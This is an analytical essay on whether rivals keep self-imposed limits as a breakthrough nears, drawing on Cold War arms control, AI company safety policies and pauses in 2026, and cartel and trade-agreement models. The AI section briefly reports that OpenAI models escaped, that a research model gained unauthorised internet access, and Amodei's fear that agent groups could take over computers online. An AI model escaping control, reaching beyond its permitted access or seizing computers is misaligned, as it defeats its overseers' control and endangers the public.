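During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union several times considered limiting a weapon that one of them expected to have soon. Four episodes are well documented: the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, the pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, the arrival of multiple-warhead missiles around 1970, and the missile defence treaty of 1972 to 2002. In each, it matters who thought the weapon was near, how much the other side could see, and what reason leaders gave for their choice.

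### The hydrogen bomb test of 1952

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms and can be about a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. President Truman ordered work on it in January 1950, and American scientists found a promising design in March 1951. They planned a full-scale test, code-named Mike, for November 1, 1952.

In April 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed a panel to advise on disarmament. Its chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and its members included Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war. Acheson wanted long-term ideas, but the panel tried to stop the planned hydrogen bomb test (Galison and Bernstein 1989, *In Any Light*).

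Bush took the proposal to Acheson. He gave his reasons in 1954 at Oppenheimer's security hearing, in testimony reprinted in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002). The test would take place three days before a presidential election and leave the winner to deal with the consequences. It would also end the chance of the only agreement with Moscow he thought possible, a promise by both sides to stop testing. Bush called such a promise "self-policing", because each side would know immediately if the other broke it. Nuclear explosions leave debris that drifts across borders, and American aircraft had detected the first Soviet atomic test that way in 1949. The panel believed that nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing it, so a test ban would stop the weapon without inspectors in laboratories.

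Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, objected that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it. Outsiders could detect a test but not the years of work before it. He also doubted that monitoring from abroad would always be good enough, and hoped that an American hydrogen bomb might frighten the Soviets into accepting disarmament.

American officials thought the hydrogen bomb was close but were not sure it would work. In 1951 the director of the Los Alamos laboratory gave even odds that the Mike test would fail, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Fourteen*. Even if the test succeeded, the United States would need about 18 more months to produce a usable weapon.

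They knew much less about the Soviet programme. McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary, circulated minutes of its June meeting with *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952). One guest, a specialist on the Soviet Union, saw no reason to delay the test because Moscow would build bigger weapons in any case. A scientist disagreed, arguing that a successful American test would spur the Soviets on and that without it they might not go ahead.

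The minutes also record an argument that larger stockpiles had given states less reason to cheat. In the late 1940s, experts had feared that two or three hidden atomic bombs could decide a war. By 1952 stockpiles had grown so much that a few hidden bombs would make little difference. The panel's technical guests therefore thought that a few hundred inspectors would be enough, since they would only need to catch a major secret effort.

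Bush believed that a hydrogen bomb would be more useful to the Soviets than to the United States, because American atomic bombs were already big enough for most Soviet targets, while the Soviets had "the great targets of New York and Chicago". That made a ban attractive to the United States but gave the Soviets less reason to accept or keep one.

The proposal found no support in Washington. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the weapon, and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett suggested destroying the papers on the idea. Truman would have liked a short delay to keep the test out of the election campaign, but his advisers thought even that was too wasteful. The Mike device exploded on schedule and destroyed the island it stood on.

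Nobody had asked Moscow about an agreement before the American Mike test, and Bundy later wrote in The New York Review of Books that the two governments may have missed a great opportunity for arms control. The Soviets tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after Mike. Galison and Bernstein see the gap as evidence that the United States had been ahead, as Oppenheimer and Bush had believed. A short delay would therefore have carried little risk. It is much less certain that a delay would have produced an agreement, since Bush accepted that the Soviets would have pursued the bomb anyway without international control. He thought American progress affected only how fast they could go.

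A test ban would also have been hard to trust, because the absence of tests would not have shown whether a state was complying or preparing to cheat. On August 7, 1953, Lewis Strauss, the new head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned President Eisenhower that the Soviets had not tested an atomic bomb for almost two years. He suspected they were moving straight to the hydrogen bomb, and five days later they tested their thermonuclear device.

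The United States also decided against a pause after it had the hydrogen bomb. In March 1954 it tested a version that an aircraft could carry, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Eisenhower considered a joint halt to testing, mainly to repair America's reputation, but dropped the idea in June because the defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strauss opposed it. A halt then would have preserved an American lead, so the desire to finish a new weapon cannot be the only reason the United States refused to stop.

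### The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The moratorium was based on separate public statements, with no treaty or inspectors. After a last Soviet explosion in early November, none of the three tested for almost 34 months.

By March 1961, American officials still had not settled how much they were giving up by halting nuclear tests. Early in 1958 a working group, whose report the State Department later published, could not agree whether a halt would help or hurt the United States militarily. Three years later another panel was still working on the question, and the outline sent with *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* left out the section comparing a test ban with unlimited testing because the panel had not finished it.

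The American commitment to the nuclear testing moratorium weakened well before the moratorium ended. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. During the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran nuclear experiments so small that officials did not count them as tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure on Eisenhower and then on President Kennedy to end the moratorium. The State Department's *August 1961*, a list of American documents from that month, includes an August 8 request for a standby plan to resume testing.

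The Soviets resumed testing first. They announced new tests on August 30 and exploded the first bomb two days later. More than fifty explosions followed in about two months, including one of roughly 50 megatons that remains the largest nuclear explosion in history.

Soviet designers had new warheads ready to test, and the Soviet Union had carried out fewer than half as many tests as the United States before the pause. But none of the new designs promised a decisive advantage, and the giant bomb was too heavy to be of much military use. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers, told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in July that new tests would mainly help the Americans, but Khrushchev overruled him.

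Moscow publicly justified resuming nuclear tests by citing the Western military build-up, the crisis over Berlin and the tests of France, an American ally that had not joined the moratorium. East Germany had begun to build the Berlin Wall less than three weeks before the announcement. The Soviets probably wanted both to improve their weapons and to intimidate the West, and the timing fits intimidation better.

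Each side could detect a large explosion within hours or days, but either could prepare for one without being observed. The Soviet series must have taken months to organise, yet the announcement surprised Washington. The United States exploded a bomb underground within about two weeks, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets. Slow preparation can therefore set the complying side back as much as slow detection. Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

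In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' tests from outside their territory. They remained free to test underground. The Soviet Union had ended an informal test moratorium in September 1961, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits again within two years, after both had completed the large tests they wanted.

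### Multiple-warhead missiles

Early long-range missiles carried one warhead, or several that fell close together. In the 1960s American engineers developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send each of its warheads to a different target. MIRVs increase the advantage of striking first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker must use all its missiles to destroy 500 silos. With three, it can attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve.

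The United States first flight-tested its MIRVs in August 1968, and the Soviet Union first tested its own in 1973. A ban on flight tests would have been easy to monitor, since radars, ships and satellites could track a missile and its warheads. But once the United States had finished testing, outsiders could not tell how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, so a reliable ban on MIRVs would have required inspectors to look inside. The leading side could therefore end the period of easy verification by completing its tests.

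The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, days after the first American tests, delayed the arms talks that the two governments had planned to start in 1968. President Nixon then wanted time to review his policy, and the talks did not open until November 1969. The American tests continued throughout. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons.

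That month each side proposed a MIRV ban that suited itself. The American version banned testing and deployment and required inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused. It would have stopped the Soviets before their first test, after the Americans had done many. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but allowed testing, so the Soviets could have caught up. Nobody could have verified that factories had stopped production. Two months later the United States began to deploy its first MIRVs. The 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) limited the number of missile launchers but not warheads.

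American officials said they needed MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, which they feared would spread beyond Moscow. The 1972 treaty on missile defence removed most of that danger, but the MIRV programme continued, much as the atomic bomb project had continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed. The armed services wanted MIRVs, and Nixon needed their support for the arms talks.

The American lead in MIRVs lasted about five years. In the mid-1970s, the Soviets began deploying their own on larger missiles that could carry more warheads than the American ones. American officials then began to worry about the safety of their own silos. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the policy as Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. Washington had given up a ban for a temporary advantage, and the Soviets would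 probably have rejected any ban that left them permanently behind.

### A treaty that outlasted a greater temptation

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also signed in 1972, allowed each side only two small sites for shooting down missiles, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. If neither side could block the other's retaliation, neither could attack safely, and neither had to build more missiles to get through the other's defences. The treaty permitted laboratory research but banned testing or deploying defences based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers.

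In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Much of the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), concerned weapons in space. A working shield would have come close to giving the United States a decisive strategic advantage, but the treaty survived.

Few specialists thought such a shield was near. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society judged that scientists would need at least ten more years of research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could shoot down missiles. SDI also met neither of the conditions for deployment set by Nitze, by then an adviser to Reagan: the defence had to survive an attack on itself, and each addition had to cost less than the extra missiles that would defeat it.

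Both sides strained the treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of it that would have allowed tests of space weapons based on new technology. Congress and American allies protested, so the administration kept the programme within the old reading for the time being, and Congress later refused to fund tests that went beyond it. The Soviets, meanwhile, were building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983, years before it could have worked. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

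SDI was a distant prospect and left an existing agreement in place, but it did block a new one. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. He argued that the United States needed protection against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, such as North Korea, and that the treaty prevented the necessary tests. The planned missile defence was far more modest than Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative and much closer to working. The United States installed the first interceptors in silos in Alaska in 2004.

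Russia was also much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. President Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, and in May 2002 he signed a new treaty on warhead reductions. The stronger response came only in 2018, when Putin presented several new weapons designed to evade missile defences and blamed the withdrawal for them.

The breakout condition helps explain why the treaty survived the 1980s, when the prize was larger, but not 2001. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that keeping the treaty was worth 100 to the United States in both periods. Suppose also that success in the 1980s was worth 500 but had only a 2 percent chance, and that failure would have started a race worth 60. The expected gain from trying is then 0.02 × 400 = 8, and the expected loss is 0.98 × 40, or about 39. For 2001, suppose success was worth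 only 150 but had a 50 percent chance, and that failure would have left the United States with 90 because Russia could do little in response. The expected gain is now 0.5 × 50 = 25, and the expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5. A smaller prize can therefore do more harm to an agreement if it is within reach and the rival is weak.

### Were new weapons really the cause?

Domestic politics affected all four cases, though not always in the same direction. Before the 1952 election, officials worried that disarmament would become a "political football", according to the State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952). A note at the Truman Library (1952) records that the panel feared leaks so much that it asked whether to write a report at all. But Truman was not running again, and his senior advisers wanted the hydrogen bomb for its own sake, so the election probably affected how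 they handled the proposal more than whether they accepted it. In the 1980s domestic politics protected restraint, because Congress controlled the money for SDI.

Crises may also explain why the agreements failed. American and Chinese soldiers were fighting in Korea in 1952, and the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) mentions an end to that fighting as a precondition for disarmament. Crises over Berlin and Czechoslovakia played a similar part in the next two cases. A crisis makes a new weapon more valuable and the rival less trustworthy at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate. However, crises do not always destroy restraint. The 1963 test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

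Distrust alone cannot explain why the ABM Treaty survived the 1980s while the moratorium collapsed, because distrust was strong throughout the Cold War. And the treaty ended when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good.

The choice of cases is a bigger difficulty, because historians write about weapons that states built, such as the hydrogen bomb and MIRVs, while a weapon that nobody pursued leaves few documents. The Outer Space Treaty has banned nuclear weapons in orbit since 1967, and no state is known to have stationed one there, although the technology has been available for decades. The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons on a huge scale for many years, with no sudden breakthrough to explain it. A fair test would need many more agreements, both kept and broken, including the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the Iran nuclear deal.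 It would also need better Soviet records, since three of the four decisions here were American.

| Case | Who thought the weapon was near | What the other side could see | Main reason leaders gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb test, 1952 | American officials, with doubts | Tests, but not preparations | The Soviets would build it anyway | Restraint never began |
| Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Soviet designers, for improved warheads | Large tests, but not preparations | Western build-up, Berlin, French tests | Failed, then partly recovered in 1963 |
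| MIRVs, 1968–1972 | The United States, which was already testing | Flight tests, but not warheads in silos | Soviet missile defences | Restraint never began |
| ABM Treaty under SDI, 1983–1989 | Reagan hoped for a shield; most specialists thought it distant | Large radars and tests in space | The treaty allowed research | Bent but held |
| ABM Treaty, 2001–2002 | The United States, for a limited defence | Tests and interceptor sites | Missiles from smaller states | Ended with legal notice |

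Four cases cannot show that an approaching weapon makes restraint more likely to fail. If restraint failed half the time for unrelated reasons, four cases would still include at least three failures 31 percent of the time. Two of the cases involved no agreement to break, so they are better evidence about whether rivals can start restraining themselves than about whether they can continue. The cases do show that the side in the lead twice rejected a limit while its rival's tests were still easy to monitor. The ABM Treaty rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which a large enough prize breaks any agreement, however remote the prize is.

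## What have AI companies done with their own limits as rivals advanced?

Since 2018, AI companies have promised to limit their own work, and several of these promises depend on what competitors do. The promises are a smaller test of the theory than the arms agreements, but they concern AI itself. If an approaching breakthrough weakens restraint, companies can be expected to loosen their limits as rivals advance, whereas if shared danger strengthens restraint, they can be expected to slow down when the danger becomes easier to see.

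### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage before AGI could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the terms case by case, but a typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

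Under OpenAI's promise, restraint would have been strongest when the breakthrough was nearest. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts the opposite, because a developer that is behind has its best chance of winning if it cuts corners. But only OpenAI would judge whether a project was close enough to the breakthrough, and safe enough, to deserve its help.

OpenAI is not known to have ever acted on its promise to help another project finish first. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the promise out of the principles it published in April 2026. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody would control it. Helping a single project finish first would work against that aim, so OpenAI may have had reasons other than competition for dropping the promise.

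### If a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's.

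OpenAI can use this clause only after a competitor's actual release, not because of a rumour that a competitor is close to a breakthrough. That rules out the most dangerous kind of defensive defection. But if several companies adopted such a clause and each stayed only slightly more careful than its least careful competitor, that competitor would largely set the standard for all of them. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will keep using and changing the Preparedness Framework.

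### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the strictest promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, in which Anthropic accepted that it would have to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

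Anthropic could always revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. It dropped key commitments in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

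Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so its case for asking others to act was weak. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety. One company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for stronger models. RAND had concluded, for example, that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

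In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore loosened its limit because of a forecast, not because a particular rival had overtaken it, just as the railroads cut prices before an expected price war.

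Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
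| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, when a pause would hurt it most. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and a revision in April clarified that it remains free to do so. But a competitor cannot rely on that freedom as it could on a promise to pause.

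### A threshold that is hard to recognise

Anthropic's policy also shows how hard it would be to write an agreement that starts when a warning sign appears. The policy counts a model as highly capable roughly when AI can replace the company's researchers or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If effective computing power normally grew 9-fold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in one year to meet that definition. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

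In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this.

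On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, because an acceleration appears in measured results only after it has happened. A week earlier, the company had admitted that it had noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. METR could not publish some of the forecasts because Anthropic had redacted information that might help other developers. Two governments that tied their limits to such a threshold would face the same problem, and they would have less reason to believe each other.

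Meeting the threshold called for stronger security research, closer monitoring of Anthropic's own AI work, and outside review of its risk reports, but it did not oblige the company to stop. The promise to delay while ahead could also apply, but only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote later that month that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

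### The pauses of 2026

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The announcement came about a month after OpenAI's unreleased models escaped in July. Between September 20 and October 1, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

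Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei attributing the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment and denying that any incident prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

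Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would hardly slow the technology. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, which modelled three measures:

| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
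|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay achieves little because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model, although the estimates assume that the company maintains it throughout the period of rapid progress. The last estimate also makes the generous assumption that the wait covers every small improvement. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low, but even a week would be much less than six weeks.

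If Lifland is right, Anthropic gave up little of its lead in dangerous capabilities, so the delay is weak evidence that a company can resist a strong temptation. The delay may have cost Anthropic more in sales, since customers will wait longer for the next product. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

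Outsiders also cannot easily tell a real delay from a planned gap between training runs. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining and would now use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei had already called in September for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the OpenAI escape showed that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal fanatically. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over computers across the internet.

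His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety work. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. They would need government help, partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

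He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new and much more capable model to help build the next one, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait. Amodei still rejected a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

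Both essays make an American slowdown depend on the American lead over China, not on China slowing down too. Amodei wants to slow down without losing that lead, and to protect it by keeping advanced chips from China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised Amodei's argument that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and noted his support for three export-control bills.

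Lifland objects that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His plan is riskier at the start but has a better chance of leading to an agreement. Amodei's is safer for the American lead, but it gives China little reason to join.

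### How rivals and governments responded

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the first essay. OpenAI had called for the race to slow a few days earlier. The heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Endorsing a joint slowdown commits a company to little, because it can wait for the others to slow down first.

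China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He had a point, since a country that expects export controls to leave it further behind gains less from restraint.

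Trump dismissed the warnings, but his administration's Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to the plan's embedded evaluators. His adviser David Sacks asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The answer in Fudenberg and Koh's model is that a company that slows down alone may gain only a brief period of safety before its rival passes it. A company may also think it is safer than its rivals. One reader of StanislavKrym's post supposed that Anthropic sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly, and 60 percent if someone else does. Anthropic would then prefer a joint slowdown to racing, but would rather race than stop alone.

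Sacks also suspected the companies of self-interest. After the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader can gain from a rule that slows everyone, since it keeps the others behind. That motive makes the leader's proposal harder for a rival to trust, though it does not make the danger less real.

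### Did competition or danger change their behaviour?

There is moderate evidence that competition weakened the companies' limits. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pause commitment, but it also gave other reasons and was preparing for a problem it had not yet met. OpenAI's charter promise disappeared without a clear link to any rival, and OpenAI is not known to have used its 2025 clause. A rival's sudden advance did not force a company to abandon a limit in any of these cases.

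The evidence that visible danger led to restraint is stronger for OpenAI, which paused twice after its own models behaved dangerously. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic slowed down because of danger or because it was ahead. Amodei cited the OpenAI escape and faster progress, but Anthropic's lead also meant it could slow down with less fear of losing. Both companies showed more restraint in the months when automated research seemed closest, which counts against the idea that an approaching breakthrough always makes rivals race. However, the pauses were short, and no company gave up a decisive advantage.

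Companies are also an imperfect guide to how states behave. Companies answer to a government, which took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June, according to Parekh. They also compete for staff, which puts them under a kind of pressure that governments don't face from each other. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies often become more interested in that practice.

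The company record may make restraint look weaker than it would be between states, because companies made most of these promises alone and did not lose a rival's cooperation by dropping them. But a company that falls behind loses customers, and its employees can go to work for the winner. A government that expects to fall under a rival's power has much more to fear, and might keep racing despite a danger that made these companies pause.

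## Can looser terms keep an agreement alive when temptation rises?

A cartel that can lower its price in a boom may survive where a rigid one fails completely. In the earlier example, two firms with a discount factor of 0.55 could each earn 10 in a slack period and 30 in a boom by charging the monopoly price. But at that price each firm would gain by cheating in a boom, so they lowered the boom price, accepted a boom profit of about 15.7 each, and kept colluding.

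Suppose instead that the firms can only charge the monopoly price or compete. They then compete in every boom and earn nothing in those periods, so their average profit falls to 5 per period. A firm that cheats in a slack period gains 10 and now loses only (0.55 / 0.45) × 5, or about 6.1, in future profits. The firms can therefore no longer collude in slack periods either, although the temptation to cheat in those periods is the same as before.

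With these profits, the rigid cartel needs a discount factor of at least 0.60 to survive, while the flexible one needs only 0.50. Rotemberg and Saloner still found all-or-nothing terms appealing because such terms are simpler and less delicate. Firms that adjust their price have to agree on how strong demand is and how far to cut. If an AI limit changed with the temptation to break it, two governments that distrust each other would have to make similar judgements.

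### Tariffs that rise to keep trade open

Countries that agree to keep tariffs low face the same problem as a cartel. A large country that taxes imports pushes down the price foreign sellers receive, so it gains partly at their expense. In *A Theory of Managed Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (1990) showed that the temptation to raise tariffs is greatest when trade is heaviest, and that countries can save their agreement by raising tariffs together for a while.

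In the model, two countries trade one product, and the amount each produces varies randomly from period to period. Both see how much they would trade without tariffs, then set their tariffs simultaneously. If either breaks the agreement, each sets the tariff that is best for itself from then on, which halves trade.

The gain from cheating on free trade grows with the square of the trade volume, so the threat of a trade war can protect free trade only up to a certain volume. Suppose that volume is 100. If a surge would bring trade to 150, cheating would gain a country 2.25 times as much as the threat can deter. The model's formulas imply that both countries should then charge a tariff that cuts trade to 125, compared with 75 in a trade war. The countries lose a sixth of their trade while the surge lasts, but they keep the agreement.

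A small adjustment does not always help. Bagwell and Staiger also consider countries that limit the quantity traded instead of taxing it. A cheating country would set a much tighter quota than the agreed one. Tightening the agreed quota slightly therefore makes compliance less valuable and leaves cheating as profitable as before. Once trade passes the critical volume, the countries must cut the quota sharply or not at all.

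Some evidence supports the theory. Bown and Crowley (2009), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, found that American import policy between 1997 and 2006 fitted the theory's predictions, including that new tariffs become more likely as imports grow and less likely where imports usually vary a lot. But firms that lose sales to imports also lobby for protection, so tariffs could rise when imports surge even if no government was trying to save an agreement.

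### Escape clauses that cost something

In the managed-trade model, both countries ease their terms together, whereas an escape clause lets one country suspend a promise without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that such a clause works only if using it carries some penalty.

Their governments face pressure from domestic firms that nobody can predict. In each period a government can comply, cheat, or use the clause and pay its price. Suppose that keeping the agreement alive is worth 8 to a government:

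- If the price is 1, the government uses the clause whenever ignoring the limit would gain it more than 1, so the limit restrains it very little.
- If the price is 6, it complies under ordinary pressure, pays in an emergency, and returns to the agreement afterwards.
- If the price is 9, it never pays. It abandons the agreement the first time cheating would gain it more than 8.

The history of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, suggests that governments use an escape clause more often when it imposes a lighter burden on them. A country that used the treaty's formal escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation. Governments used that clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. The antidumping clause, which allows duties on goods sold below fair value, imposed a lighter burden, and governments used it more than 2,000 times after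 1970. Negotiators later eased the burden of the formal clause by ruling out retaliation for the first three years.

A government accepts the penalty publicly because it wants the others to keep cooperating, so no court has to enforce it. An international body only has to confirm that the penalty was carried out. The other side does not have to judge whether the emergency is real, since a government that would gain little from an exception has no reason to accept the penalty. An AI agreement could work the same way, for example by requiring a government that wanted to exceed a limit to first switch off part of its computing power under inspection.

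Rosendorff and Milner note that the ABM Treaty, most of the SALT agreements and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no clause for temporary suspension. They suggest this is because domestic pressure is more predictable in arms control than in trade. Another likely reason is that missiles built during a suspension would still exist afterwards, whereas the harm from a temporary tariff mostly ends with the tariff.

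### Bigger battleships by agreement

The naval treaties between the world wars had such clauses. The London treaty of 1930 limited the American, British and Japanese fleets, but France and Italy did not accept its main limits. The negotiators therefore added the "escalator" clause, which the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) called an afterthought. If new ships built by an outsider threatened the security of one of the three countries, that country could exceed its limits, and the other two could then increase their own fleets in proportion.

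Its first uses were modest. In 1936 Britain invoked it to keep five old cruisers, and Japan responded by keeping a 3,120-ton cruiser it had been due to give up, according to a Japanese note published by the State Department.

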